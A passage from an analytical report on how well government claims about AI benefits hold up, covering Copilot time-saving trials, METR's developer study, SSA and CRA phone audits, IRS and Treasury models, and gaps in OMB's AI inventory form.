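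Finally, saved time may not reduce spending or increase output. Over 70% of users agreed that Copilot cut time on routine work and let them spend more on strategic tasks. This is the best evidence that a high share of the saved time went to valued work, but it is also an opinion, and it doesn't establish how many of the 26 minutes went to those tasks. The minutes also come in small pieces, such as nine from scheduling meetings. A caseworker who finishes a form early might start another case or have a less hurried afternoon. A less hurried afternoon has some value to the caseworker, but the department pays the same salary and decides the same number of cases.

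The Treasury defines an efficiency as the same output for less money or more output for the same money. The official estimate of AI's potential in the civil service is £6.3 billion a year, but only £1.1 billion of that, about 17%, is a reduction in costs. The rest is staff time, which counts as an efficiency only if managers use it to cut spending or increase output.

### Fifty-six minutes for programmers

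The Government Digital Service (GDS) used much the same method for AI coding assistants, which suggest and explain computer code, and got a larger figure from a much smaller group. Its *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) reports that GDS offered 2,500 licences from November 2024 to February 2025. Departments assigned about 1,900, staff activated about 1,270, and the main analysis used 424 survey responses. Respondents reported saving an average of 56 minutes per working day, or 28 days a year. The title of the UK government's press release, *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*, applied the figure to government coders, though the main analysis used about one response for every six licences offered.

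The coding trial is the clearer example of overlapping tasks. GDS attributed 24 of the 56 minutes to creating code or analysis, 21 to reviewing it and 10 to learning, which add up to almost the whole total. It warned that these answers might overlap and inflate the overall saving. For example, a programmer who gets help with a function in an unfamiliar language could count the same ten minutes as both creating and learning. In the Copilot trial, the savings for drafting documents, making presentations and scheduling add up to 52 minutes, twice the daily average. GDS took the 19 minutes for presentations as a sign that staff could save more if they used Copilot for this more often. Part of the gap may arise because few people do all these tasks in a day, but users may also have overestimated the saving on each.

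GDS's usage logs for GitHub Copilot, one of the two coding tools, do not fit well with the survey. On an average day, 418 of the 1,100 people with an active licence used it. If the 56 minutes were saved only on days when people used the tool, the average licence holder would save about 11 days a year, not 28. The Christmas break probably lowered the daily count, and the logs for the second month are missing. Only 39% of survey respondents thought their productivity would fall if they lost the assistant, which is odd given that they reported saving nearly an hour a day.

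Programmers accepted 15.8% of the lines of code that GitHub Copilot suggested. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) described this as the share of code that programmers used without further edits, and reported the technology department's view that it showed engineers were checking the output carefully. They may have been, but checking takes time, and programmers also have to read many of the suggestions they reject.

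The Government Digital Service (GDS) named optimism bias as another possible cause of overestimation, and acknowledged that it could not compare individuals over time because it had not tracked them between surveys. The government's website labels the findings an "independent report", although GDS ran the trial and assessed the results. Kanishka Narayan, the technology minister, responded to the findings by talking of "a £45bn jackpot". GDS's blog post *Why you should use AI coding assistants in the public sector* (2025) gives the 56-minute figure just before its advice on building a business case, though it keeps the word "reported" and refers readers to the full list of limitations. Markson also mentions an evaluation of Copilot at the Department for Business and Trade that found reported time savings but no evidence of productivity benefits.

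### What the US form asks about benefits

US agencies do not have to supply even a survey average. The benefits field on OMB's inventory form covers only expected benefits and does not call for a number, a baseline or a source. The form has no field for measured results or cost. The wording is the same for a tool that an agency is still buying and for one that staff have used for five years, so an agency can keep reporting expected benefits long after it could have measured the actual ones.

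According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, a summary from the council of agencies' chief information officers, the 2024 inventory linked uses to specific contracts and solicitations, which gave outsiders a way to find the cost in spending records. Instead of these links, the 2025 form asks only for the vendor's name, and OMB has dropped its questions about computing resources. The CIO Council summarised the 2024 answers about benefits as themes, such as "streamlined business processes" and "improved decision-making", with no total in hours or dollars.

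US agencies report common commercial tools collectively, so they would usually not answer the benefits question for Copilot. Suppose the Department of Energy repeated the British trial and announced that Copilot saved its staff 26 minutes a day. Its published licence estimates would supply the number of users, but a congressional committee would have to ask for its usage logs, invoices and survey questions to get the other terms in the formula.

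## What controlled trials and audits found when they tested claimed benefits

A congressional committee could use the usage logs, invoices and survey questions behind a savings claim to redo the arithmetic, but it still wouldn't know how long the work would have taken without the AI or whether the faster work was good. To find out, someone has to compare people who have the tool with people who don't, or check the agency's output against the right answers. A few departments, auditors and researchers have done this.

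### A diary of 1,424 tasks

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences that the department gave its staff from October to December 2024, as part of the same cross-government trial that produced the 26-minute figure. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers. The department assigned the rest at random across grades and directorates, to include the views of staff who were not already enthusiasts.

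Licence holders kept a diary for one week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, described 1,424 tasks.

The department then corrected for two problems that a simple survey misses. It counted the time spent as a loss if a user had discarded Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. Someone who spent half an hour making a picture and never used it was therefore counted as losing half an hour, however long the picture would have taken by hand.

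| Task | Times logged | Hours saved, as reported | After correcting for unused output | After also correcting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports and briefings | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
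| Presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The department gave no daily total, but we can calculate one by multiplying each average by the number of tasks and dividing by 300 people and five days. This gives a saving of nearly an hour per person per day as reported, and about 24 minutes after both corrections. The corrections may remove slightly too much, since a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted can still be useful.

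The 24-minute estimate is close to the government's figure of 26 but only weakly supports it. Both depend on users guessing how long the work would have taken without Copilot, and keen volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries. About a third of the volunteers responded, compared with fewer than a fifth of the people who received a licence at random. The department did not weight the results, because the two groups were about equally satisfied with Copilot, but that does not show that they saved the same amount of time.

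### Eleven people and a stopwatch

To check the diaries, the department watched six Copilot users do short tasks, along with five colleagues in similar jobs who worked without it. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
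| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users had a large advantage on summaries, and their summaries were also more accurate. The Excel result contradicts the diaries, where the reported saving was more than half an hour per analysis even after both corrections. Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate and somebody would have had to fix them, so measuring only time would overstate the benefit.

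Each average comes from a few people, who may have differed in skill, and the department treats the sessions only as a supplement to the diaries. The sessions can't establish that Copilot slows down data analysis in general, but they suggest that users' impressions can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

The department also checked whether the saved time had increased output and found no robust evidence that it had. None of the six colleagues without licences who were asked reported seeing productivity improve among Copilot users. Some users said they spent the time on strategic work, while others took a lunchtime walk or went to training.

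This finding is easy to overstate. The department noted that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it. Six people would also be unlikely to notice a colleague gaining 24 minutes in a seven- or eight-hour working day. But the department's own summary, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), understates the finding by omitting it, though it gives the satisfaction score and lists the tasks on which Copilot did and did not save time.

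The department gave Copilot licences to about 300 people at random. It could have learned more by running a controlled trial that compared their work with that of similar staff without licences. It would have needed an output to count in both groups, such as briefings completed or cases closed.

### Users and non-users at the Department for Work and Pensions

The clearest British comparison comes from the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The department gave 3,549 licences to head office staff from October 2024 to March 2025. It surveyed 1,716 of these users and 2,535 staff without a licence, chosen at random to match the users' grades and business areas. It then used statistical regression, in effect comparing users with non-users who had similar jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI.

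The department estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day, about a quarter below the survey figure of 26. Users also rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

Comparing staff with and without Copilot removes some of the upward bias in a survey of users alone. Staff who like AI may work faster or rate themselves more highly whether or not they have Copilot. The department could adjust for this because it had asked both groups about their attitudes to AI. The timing also helped, since the department did not give everyone a free version of Copilot until April 2025, after the surveys.

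Other problems remain, and the department names them. Staff volunteered for licences or colleagues nominated them, nobody measured their work before the trial, and every outcome is self-reported. The users also answered about a month before their licences ran out, in a survey that asked how interested they were in an extension. (77% were extremely interested.)

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The department describes them as an average saving "across 8 routine tasks", but reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails. A total would be at least 26 minutes unless Copilot slowed down other tasks, so 19 seems to be an average per task. That would add up to about two and a half hours a day across all eight tasks, which is hard to believe. Comparing 19 with 26 therefore probably means comparing two different quantities. The study is better evidence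 that Copilot saved these staff some time than of how much it saved.

### When developers misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial published in 2025, measured how far software developers' impressions of how long their work takes can differ from the actual time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial with sixteen experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

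Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

METR cautioned against generalizing the result. The developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they needed less help than newcomers would, and they used tools from early 2025. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and more people. Developers from the original trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though the margin of error for both groups included the possibility of no effect.

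METR thought the real improvement was probably larger than the new data showed, because the trial missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. In February 2026 METR announced that it would change the trial's design.

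AI tools have improved a good deal since, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to what they do now. The gap between perceived and measured speed matters more for the British coding trial, in which respondents reported saving 56 minutes a day in the winter before METR's first results. Civil servants work on different code, and some of them may have saved an hour. But their answers alone can't establish that, since METR's experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though their work was being timed.

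Another lesson from the follow-up is that the best time for an agency to run a trial is before everyone has a licence, because few staff will agree to work without a tool once they depend on it.

### Accurate figures for a phone line

In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the inspector general of the Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, to audit the agency's telephone figures. The inspector general's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) confirmed the monthly figures after auditors recalculated them from the raw data for the year to September 2025. The auditors also concluded that service had improved.

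The main figure, the average speed of answer, counts callers who immediately accept a callback as having waited zero minutes, even if the phone rings two hours later. The agency offers callbacks when the wait is more than five minutes. During the year, 23.8 million callers got a callback and 9.3 million stayed on the line until an employee answered. Only about 28% of the people who spoke to an employee therefore had a hold time to report. If each of them had held for an hour, the average would have been 17 minutes. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that in June 2025, callers who stayed on the line waited 64.5 minutes, while the published average was 13.3.

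| Average wait, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Callers who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Callers who waited for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

If the agency had counted callback waits in full, the average wait for the year would have been about an hour and a half instead of 15 minutes. Counting them in full would be too harsh, since people can do other things while they wait for a callback. But every row of the table shows an improvement, so the claim that service got better holds even if one rejects the agency's way of counting.

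The averages also leave out about 25 million calls that ended without service. Some callers hung up, some missed the callback, and some got a message to try again later. The agency also cancelled any callbacks its staff had not made by the end of the day.

The Social Security Administration (2025) said it had cut the "average wait time" from half an hour in January 2025 to seven minutes by September. A reader would reasonably take this to mean how long people waited.

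### How much of the improvement was AI

The agency's new phone platform includes a conversational chatbot that answers 74 common questions. All automated services, including older menu options such as ordering a replacement Medicare card, handled about 300,000 calls a month in the year to September 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in the following year. The total number of callers the agency served rose by 65%, to 68 million.

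By these figures, automation accounts for the whole increase. It handled roughly 31 million more calls than in the previous year, while the total rose by about 27 million, so employees must have handled about 4 million fewer. The case for the AI therefore depends on whether automation actually helped the callers counted as served.

Nobody has yet established whether the Social Security Administration's (SSA) AI phone service delivers its claimed benefits. The SSA Office of the Inspector General did not audit the new phone platform and relied on the agency's experts to describe what it had achieved. It also did not check the figures for the earlier year, which came from a different phone system. The agency had at first counted each response by the automated menu as a separate call, and corrected this in April 2025. In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of respondents said that it had resolved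 their problem at first contact, but the survey goes only to people who spoke to an employee. A caller who gave up after a useless answer from the chatbot could count as served. By mid-July 2026, the Inspector General's *Audit Reports* (2026) included no audit of the AI phone service.

Staffing probably explains some of the shorter waits. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The inspector general notes that the drop coincided with the added staff. Waits had already fallen considerably since January, when a new law brought a surge of calls, so the chatbot, the extra staff and the end of the surge may all have contributed. The agency could have measured the chatbot's effect by switching it on for some callers and not others.

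### Tax answers in Canada

Since 2019 the Canada Revenue Agency has reported that its call centres score over 87% for accuracy and quality. To test this, Canada's Auditor General, who reports to Parliament, had staff pose as ordinary callers. From February to May 2025 they made 167 calls and asked general questions about tax and benefits. The Auditor General's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that agents accurately answered 17% of the questions on individual taxes, 56% of those on benefits and 54% of those on business taxes.

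The two sets of figures differ so much because they measure different calls. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls. For individual taxes, agents gave accurate answers in 93% of calls about the caller's own account, such as checking on an application, but in only 50% of calls about general questions, such as who is eligible for something. About 80% of real calls concern a particular account, so the average for individual taxes is about 84%, close to what the agency had reported.

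The agency's figure was therefore roughly right for the average call and badly misleading for a person with a general question. (The 50% probably comes from only about ten recordings, since the auditors sampled 51 individual tax calls. The 17% comes from questions that the auditors chose, which may have been harder than usual.)

The auditors also checked 51 of the agency's own quality reviews. The agency's reviewers were fairly reliable on plain errors but missed what agents had left out. For individual taxes, they had passed 87% of calls as accurate and complete, while the auditors found 84% accurate but only 74% complete. For business taxes, they had passed every call, but the auditors found half of them complete. In one case, though, a reviewer checked only one answer, marked the call as accurate and missed that the other answers were wrong.

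The agency also uses Charlie, a chatbot it launched in 2020, to answer general questions. Charlie can't see anyone's account. The auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and it answered two correctly. Other AI tools publicly available online answered five correctly.

Six questions are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the test was partly unfair. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, told MPs in testimony published by openparliament.ca that Charlie held only general information about personal income tax, so four of the six questions were outside its subject. It could have scored two while answering every question within its subject correctly. But someone who asks Charlie about business taxes may not know about this limit, and a wrong answer can cost them money.

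iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) reports that Charlie had met the Canada Revenue Agency's 70% threshold in internal tests, and that a newer chatbot built on generative AI scored about 90% before release. An auditor would want to know who wrote the test questions and whether they resembled what taxpayers ask. According to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the new chatbot was about to draw on more than 18,000 web pages instead of 6,000. If the agency tested the chatbot on the smaller set, the 90% score is out of date.

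In this audit, the public tools gave five correct answers and Charlie gave two. Both samples are equally small, but the difference suggests that the problem was Charlie's age and narrow content, not the use of a chatbot.

### The tax models that nobody compared

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI to choose which tax returns to examine. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) is an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. One of the models sorts individual returns by how likely they are to contain errors, a job that employees called classifiers used to do by hand. IRS managers estimated that automating this work had freed 14 classifiers to examine returns, which could produce about $26.1 million a year in extra tax assessments.

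That comes to almost $1.9 million per person per year. The figure doesn't depend on how well the model works, because the managers valued the time of the people it replaced. If the model picked slightly worse returns than the classifiers had, every examiner in the division would spend more time on taxpayers who owed nothing, and the loss could exceed the gain from 14 extra examiners. The government also doesn't collect everything it assesses, because some taxpayers dispute the bill or never pay.

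The inspector general found that the IRS had no process for establishing whether its models beat the earlier methods. The IRS already tracks a measure it could have used, the no-change rate, which is the percentage of examinations that end without any adjustment to the return. Its commissioner had told Congress in February 2024 that AI could reduce such examinations. The agency could have examined some returns chosen by the model and some chosen by classifiers, and compared their no-change rates. It would have had to wait for final results, because examinations that find nothing tend to close sooner than the rest, which makes early results look worse.

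The models also learn from current returns, not from the results of past examinations. This can help because a model trained on old cases may keep looking for old kinds of error, but it means the IRS did not use its examination results to build or check the models. The agency agreed to set up a measurement plan, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. In March 2026, GAO found that the IRS did not have enough skilled staff to support its AI tools after staff cuts, and that its AI inventory did not identify how the tools would benefit the agency.

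### Treasury's fraud figures

The largest sums a US agency has credited to AI come from the Treasury's efforts against payment fraud. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M* reports that an AI process for spotting check fraud recovered over $375 million in fiscal year 2023. A year later the department announced that it had prevented or recovered over $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments, up from $652.7 million (Government Executive, 2024). The department credited $1 billion of this to machine learning on check fraud.

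No public audit appears to have tested either AI figure, and the published numbers seem inconsistent. The department confirmed that the $652.7 million for 2023 included $346.2 million in recovered payments, less than the $375 million it had said AI alone recovered that year. The categories may differ, but outsiders cannot tell how.

Crediting AI with every dollar it helps recover would also overstate its benefit. The Treasury reported that check fraud had risen by 385% since the pandemic, so the old process would probably have recovered more money too. The AI's benefit is the money recovered beyond what the Treasury would have recovered without it, minus the cost of delaying legitimate payments. The Treasury could estimate the extra recovery by running the old rules over the same checks and counting what they would have missed.

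Part of the money flows through Do Not Pay, a service that agencies use to check payments against records such as lists of people who have died. Before the AI process began, an audit by Treasury's Office of Inspector General concluded that the service needed a policy on performance metrics. The headline figure has kept growing. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that Do Not Pay helped to prevent, detect or recover a total of $11.7 billion in fiscal year 2025. Much of that probably comes from matching names against better death records, which doesn't require machine learning.

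### What a claim needs to survive a check

The claims that held up best had data from before the tool was introduced, but the size of the improvement depended on the starting date. Social Security's time to answer a phone call fell by 77% between its January 2025 peak and September 2025. Compared with September 2024, it fell from about 12 minutes to 7, or roughly 40%. An agency that chooses its comparison period before launching a tool can't pick the worst month as its baseline afterwards.

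Choosing the outcome in advance also helps, but it is not enough by itself. Social Security had made speed of answer an official goal in its strategic plan for 2022 to 2026, so it did not invent the measure to suit the result. But the agency could improve its reported speed by persuading callers to accept callbacks. It also kept changing which other figures it published. In March 2025 it added 13, including the average time on hold, and by July it had removed nearly all of them. The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year, and its staff told auditors that the website reflected what each set of leaders thought most important.

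Sometimes an agency has good reason to change a target. The Canada Revenue Agency used to aim to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and met that target partly by blocking calls before they joined the queue. The target rewarded the agency for turning people away. The agency now aims to answer 65% of calls within 15 minutes, which is much easier, though it has met this target in only one year since 2019.

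If performance measures don't count quality as well as speed, staff and software will sacrifice quality for speed. The Canadian agency based 9% of an agent's performance score on accuracy and completeness, and 45% on handling time and keeping to schedule. An AI tool judged on the same scale would score well if it gave quick wrong answers. In the British slide-making test, producing the quality scores took an analyst and a marking scheme. Without those scores, Copilot would have been credited with saving nearly eight minutes.

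Even the better studies are weakest on cost. The Department for Business and Trade left value for money to a later assessment, so its diaries give the minutes needed to calculate savings but not the price of the licences. IRS managers said the agency had spent $7.9 million on two contracts between 2019 and 2024. That is small compared with the estimated benefit of $26.1 million a year, if the estimate is right, but it is a loss if the model picks worse cases. Charlie cost over C$18 million.

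An improvement in one office can also make service worse in another. On days when Social Security's field office staff answer the national phone line, they do not serve visitors to their own offices. Managers told the inspector general that they were monitoring waits for appointments and walk-ins and had found no major problems so far. The auditors did not check this, so field office waits may have grown as phone waits fell.

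## Failures that the reporting forms do not record

OMB's AI inventory form has no question about work that a system moves elsewhere, so if Social Security shortened its phone queue by lengthening the queues in its field offices, readers of its inventory would not find out. The form also has no question about most other ways a system can fail. The table pairs nine kinds of failure with the closest question on OMB's 2025 form.

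| Failure | Closest question | Answer an agency could truthfully give |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in daily use | Did the agency test the system before launch? | Yes |
| One type of wrong decision far outnumbering others | What are the potential impacts? | False positives, without a number |
| Staff approving outputs they have not read | Has the agency established training for operators? | Yes |
| Complaints and successful appeals | Is there an appeal process? | Yes |
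| Incidents | Is there a fail-safe? | Yes |
| Accuracy that declines over time | Is there a process for ongoing monitoring? | Yes |
| Abandoned pilots | What is the stage of development? | Retired |
| Cost overruns | Who is the vendor? | The vendor's name |
| Work shifted to the public | How has the agency consulted users and the public? | A list of consultations |

The questions in seven of the nine rows apply only to high-impact systems in full use, which make up about 6% of entries. Even for those systems, OMB mostly asks whether an agency has a procedure and rarely asks what the procedure found. The hypothetical disability agency could hear 1,000 appeals against its sorting tool, grant 600 of them and report only that an appeal process exists.

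A failure may be missing from the inventory because nobody counted it, because the agency counted it but OMB did not ask, or because outsiders did not know about the AI. Adding a question to the form would reveal only the failures that agencies already count. To learn about the others, an overseer would have to make the agency start counting them, or first find out that the system exists.

### Errors nobody has counted

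*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), by de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, goes beyond the register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the law, so a US agency would not have to list it as AI, but the Dutch city lists it as high risk. In the entry, the city names the data and legal articles behind the tool, emphasises that a caseworker makes the final decision and explains how to complain. It reports its assessments of the tool's effects on data protection and fundamental rights only by answering yes to each.

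The city gave the researchers the fundamental rights assessment itself. Asked about error measures, the assessors wrote that errors happen, but "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The document also states that nobody tracks error metrics, so the city had no basis for calling the errors marginal. This is probably because the city has limited expertise and resources, which an official described to the researchers. The vendor may have tested the tool thoroughly, but the assessment does not include its results.

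The researchers described how a wrongful refusal could go unnoticed. In their example, an applicant's details in a government database are out of date, so Avola correctly applies the law to the wrong facts. The caseworker trusts the result because the tool seems simply to implement the law. The applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may correct the error without telling anyone else. If the city refused 2,000 applications a year and made this mistake in 1% of them, 20 households would be wrongly denied benefits, but an individual caseworker might see only one case, and nobody would ask the vendor for a fix.

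The researchers identified this hazard with the help of city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups. They documented no wrongful refusals and found no evidence of rights violations in the assessment. But the city does not count errors, so the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

VA has a similar gap in its hospitals and clinics, where it cannot measure how widely clinicians use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for clinical work. Staff may use both with patient information. Staff had shared 135 prompts on an internal app, and the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) classed 79 of them as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

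VA labelled neither chatbot high-impact, so it did not have to answer the safeguard questions for them. It did give that label to Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that does much the same job as the chatbots, listening to appointments and drafting notes. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to a search engine. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a chatbot, unlike a search engine, writes new text that can end up in a patient's record.

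VA staff file about 180,000 reports a year in a system for medical errors and near misses. The inspector general searched it for any mention of AI and found none. The search could have missed harm caused by chatbots, because the system had no category for AI as a cause and VA cannot tell which records staff wrote with AI. If a chatbot left a drug out of a summary and a patient got the wrong treatment, the safety manager might file the case under medication errors. VA's patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for an AI option in the list of causes but had not received a decision.

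A study cited by the inspector general found a 1.5% rate of fabricated content in AI-written clinical text, and classified 44% of the fabrications as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If these are rates per sentence and the errors fall at random, about 0.7% of sentences contain a serious fabrication, and a 30-sentence note has an 18% chance of containing at least one. VA's tools may do better or worse, and clinicians presumably catch many of the errors. OMB could not simply add a box for an error rate, because an agency could enter 0.7% or 18% for the same tool, depending on whether it counted sentences or notes.

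The chatbots could also get worse without anyone changing them. At the time of the review, neither could search the web, so their medical information became outdated as treatment guidance changed. VA has since turned on web search for Copilot Chat.

The VA Office of Inspector General's memo *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned of the safety risk in January. VA responded by planning an AI category for the reporting system and a campaign to get staff to use it. Its target for completing the work recommended in the full review is April 2027. AI-related reports should then rise, and a legislator would be wrong to take the first increase as evidence that the tools had become more dangerous.

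### Errors an agency knows about but need not report

ICE reportedly found a serious error in an AI system it used for recruitment. According to Futurism, citing NBC, the system was meant to read recruits' résumés and pick out people with law-enforcement experience for a shorter training course. It put most new applicants on that course because it accepted any résumé containing the word "officer", including those of mall security officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. ICE was said to be checking its rosters so that it could call recruits back for more training.

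The agency knew the cause of the error and could work out whom it affected, so reporting it would have taken little effort. But OMB's form has no field for incidents. It is unclear whether the tool that made the error was the résumé screener that ICE listed in its January inventory. If it was not, the new tool's entry still did not describe the earlier tool's error.

Auditors have measured some of the other failures in this group. Social Security's phone data contained the 25 million calls that ended without service, and those callers had to call again, visit an office or give up. An agency that has such figures could publish them now, but its inventory entry does not require them.

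### Systems outsiders did not know about

In 2025 VA cancelled hundreds of contracts as part of the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. According to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, VA had not disclosed that AI played a prominent part in choosing them. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with the cost-cutting team DOGE, had written a tool that scanned VA contracts and labelled those it classified as dispensable "MUNCHABLE".

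ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and found that the tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, nearly a thousand times less. At $34 million each, 1,100 contracts would total $37.4 billion. There is no evidence that anyone claimed this sum as savings, but such an error could easily have become a benefit claim. Experts whom ProPublica consulted found that the AI had not processed the full text of the contracts.

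Lavingia acknowledged flaws and blamed them partly on a lack of time and proper tools. He also said he knew that others would vet his list before VA made a final decision. They may have done so, since VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, far fewer than the tool flagged. An outsider would need to match the flagged contracts to the cancelled ones to check, and VA's lists were not good enough for that. According to ProPublica, Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than VA had disclosed, and found significant errors in the information it had disclosed.

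If VA had filed an inventory entry during the review, it probably would not have helped much. Cancelling a supplier's contract is not obviously a decision about anyone's rights or safety, so VA could have labelled the tool not high-impact and skipped the safeguard questions. The public would still have learned that the tool existed and what it was for, and reporters and senators could have asked about it.

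An agency can also delete a system's entry without saying what happened to the system. In its July 2026 update, Homeland Security deleted its entry for AskTSA, which sorted travellers' queries and summarised their concerns for airport security staff. FedScoop reported that the tool had been in use since December 2024 and that the department gave no reason for the deletion. OMB lets agencies remove uses that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, but not ones they have just retired. Either AskTSA is still running and the department thinks it no longer has to list it, or the department stopped using it and should have said so.

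The January inventory did at least list the Coast Guard's retired camera system, but wrongly as a pilot. The July update showed that the system had been operational since September 2024.

### Hurricane Score

ICE's Hurricane Score rated how likely people with pending immigration cases were to abscond. It is the best-documented example of a risk that disappeared from an entry while the system was still in use. ICE began using the score in February 2019. According to Fortune (2024), the department's chief AI officer wrote in a 2024 letter to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law that the inputs included the person's number of violations, their time in the supervision programme and whether they had a travel document. He added that officers considered the score along with other information.

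Das and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 entries. They also recorded the questions, so readers can see what OMB changed between the two years.

| Subject | ICE's 2024 answer | ICE's 2025 answer | Change in OMB's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | False positives and bias | False positives | "Key risks" became "potential impacts" |
| Contesting a score | An established fallback and escalation process | The law precludes an appeal | OMB now asked only about an appeal process |
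| Demographic features | Included country of origin | Did not include it | New options, and no box for explaining "other" |

ICE may not have changed its practice on appeals. An office could answer both questions honestly if it had a way to escalate a complaint to a supervisor but no formal appeal. Country of origin may have disappeared because the 2025 form had no suitable option for it.

ICE's omission of bias is much harder to excuse. A question about potential impacts covers bias at least as clearly as one about key risks, and ICE had named the problem a year earlier. But OMB made the omission easier by dropping its separate question about demographic differences in performance. ICE also began describing the score as "one of many factors" in managing a case, which makes an error sound less important, though errors are no less likely.

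The escalation route was probably of little use even in 2024, because people cannot contest a score they do not know they have. According to Tech Policy Press, the inventory indicated that the department would not notify the person or their lawyer of the output. OMB dropped its question about notice in 2025, so readers could not discover this obstacle from the later entry.

Neither entry, as Das and colleagues describe them, gives an error rate. ICE's 2024 answer mentioned error analysis, so the agency presumably had some figures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 people would abscond, and that 80% of them get a high score, as do 20% of everyone else. ICE would give high scores to 400 people who would abscond and 1,900 who would not. The agency could truthfully say that the score catches four out of five absconders, although 83% of the people with high scores would not abscond.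 The phrase "false positives" in its entry would describe this system and a far more accurate one equally well.

Such a score is also hard to monitor. If officers supervise people with high scores more strictly, some who would have left will stay, and the score will look less accurate than it was. Stricter supervision also gives people more chances to commit violations, which raise the score. ICE could have separated these effects only by comparing people under similar supervision, and the inventory has no field that would show whether it tried.

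ICE retired the tool sometime between January and July 2026, after about seven years. The 2024 form had a field for the retirement date, but OMB removed it for 2025, and no version of the form has had a field for the reason. The form also has no field for whether officers have reviewed the supervision terms they set with the score's help.

### Human review on paper and in practice

Agencies often answer doubts about an AI system by pointing to the person who checks it. VA wrote that its radiology tool Nediser always needs a human in the loop. In an entry that Das and colleagues quote, Homeland Security wrote that one matching tool's results "can only be utilized for investigative leads", but it did not explain how analysts weigh a match. Just Security pointed out that officials had rated some uses in the department's 2024 inventory as not rights-impacting because a human reviews the output.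 As a result, the department did not have to answer questions that might have tested that review.

Staff and contract cuts put such promises in doubt. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department IT official who called a human in the loop "untenable", told a conference in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to Will, Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back to staff, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks. A Customs and Border Protection adviser speaking at the same event favoured keeping humans involved.

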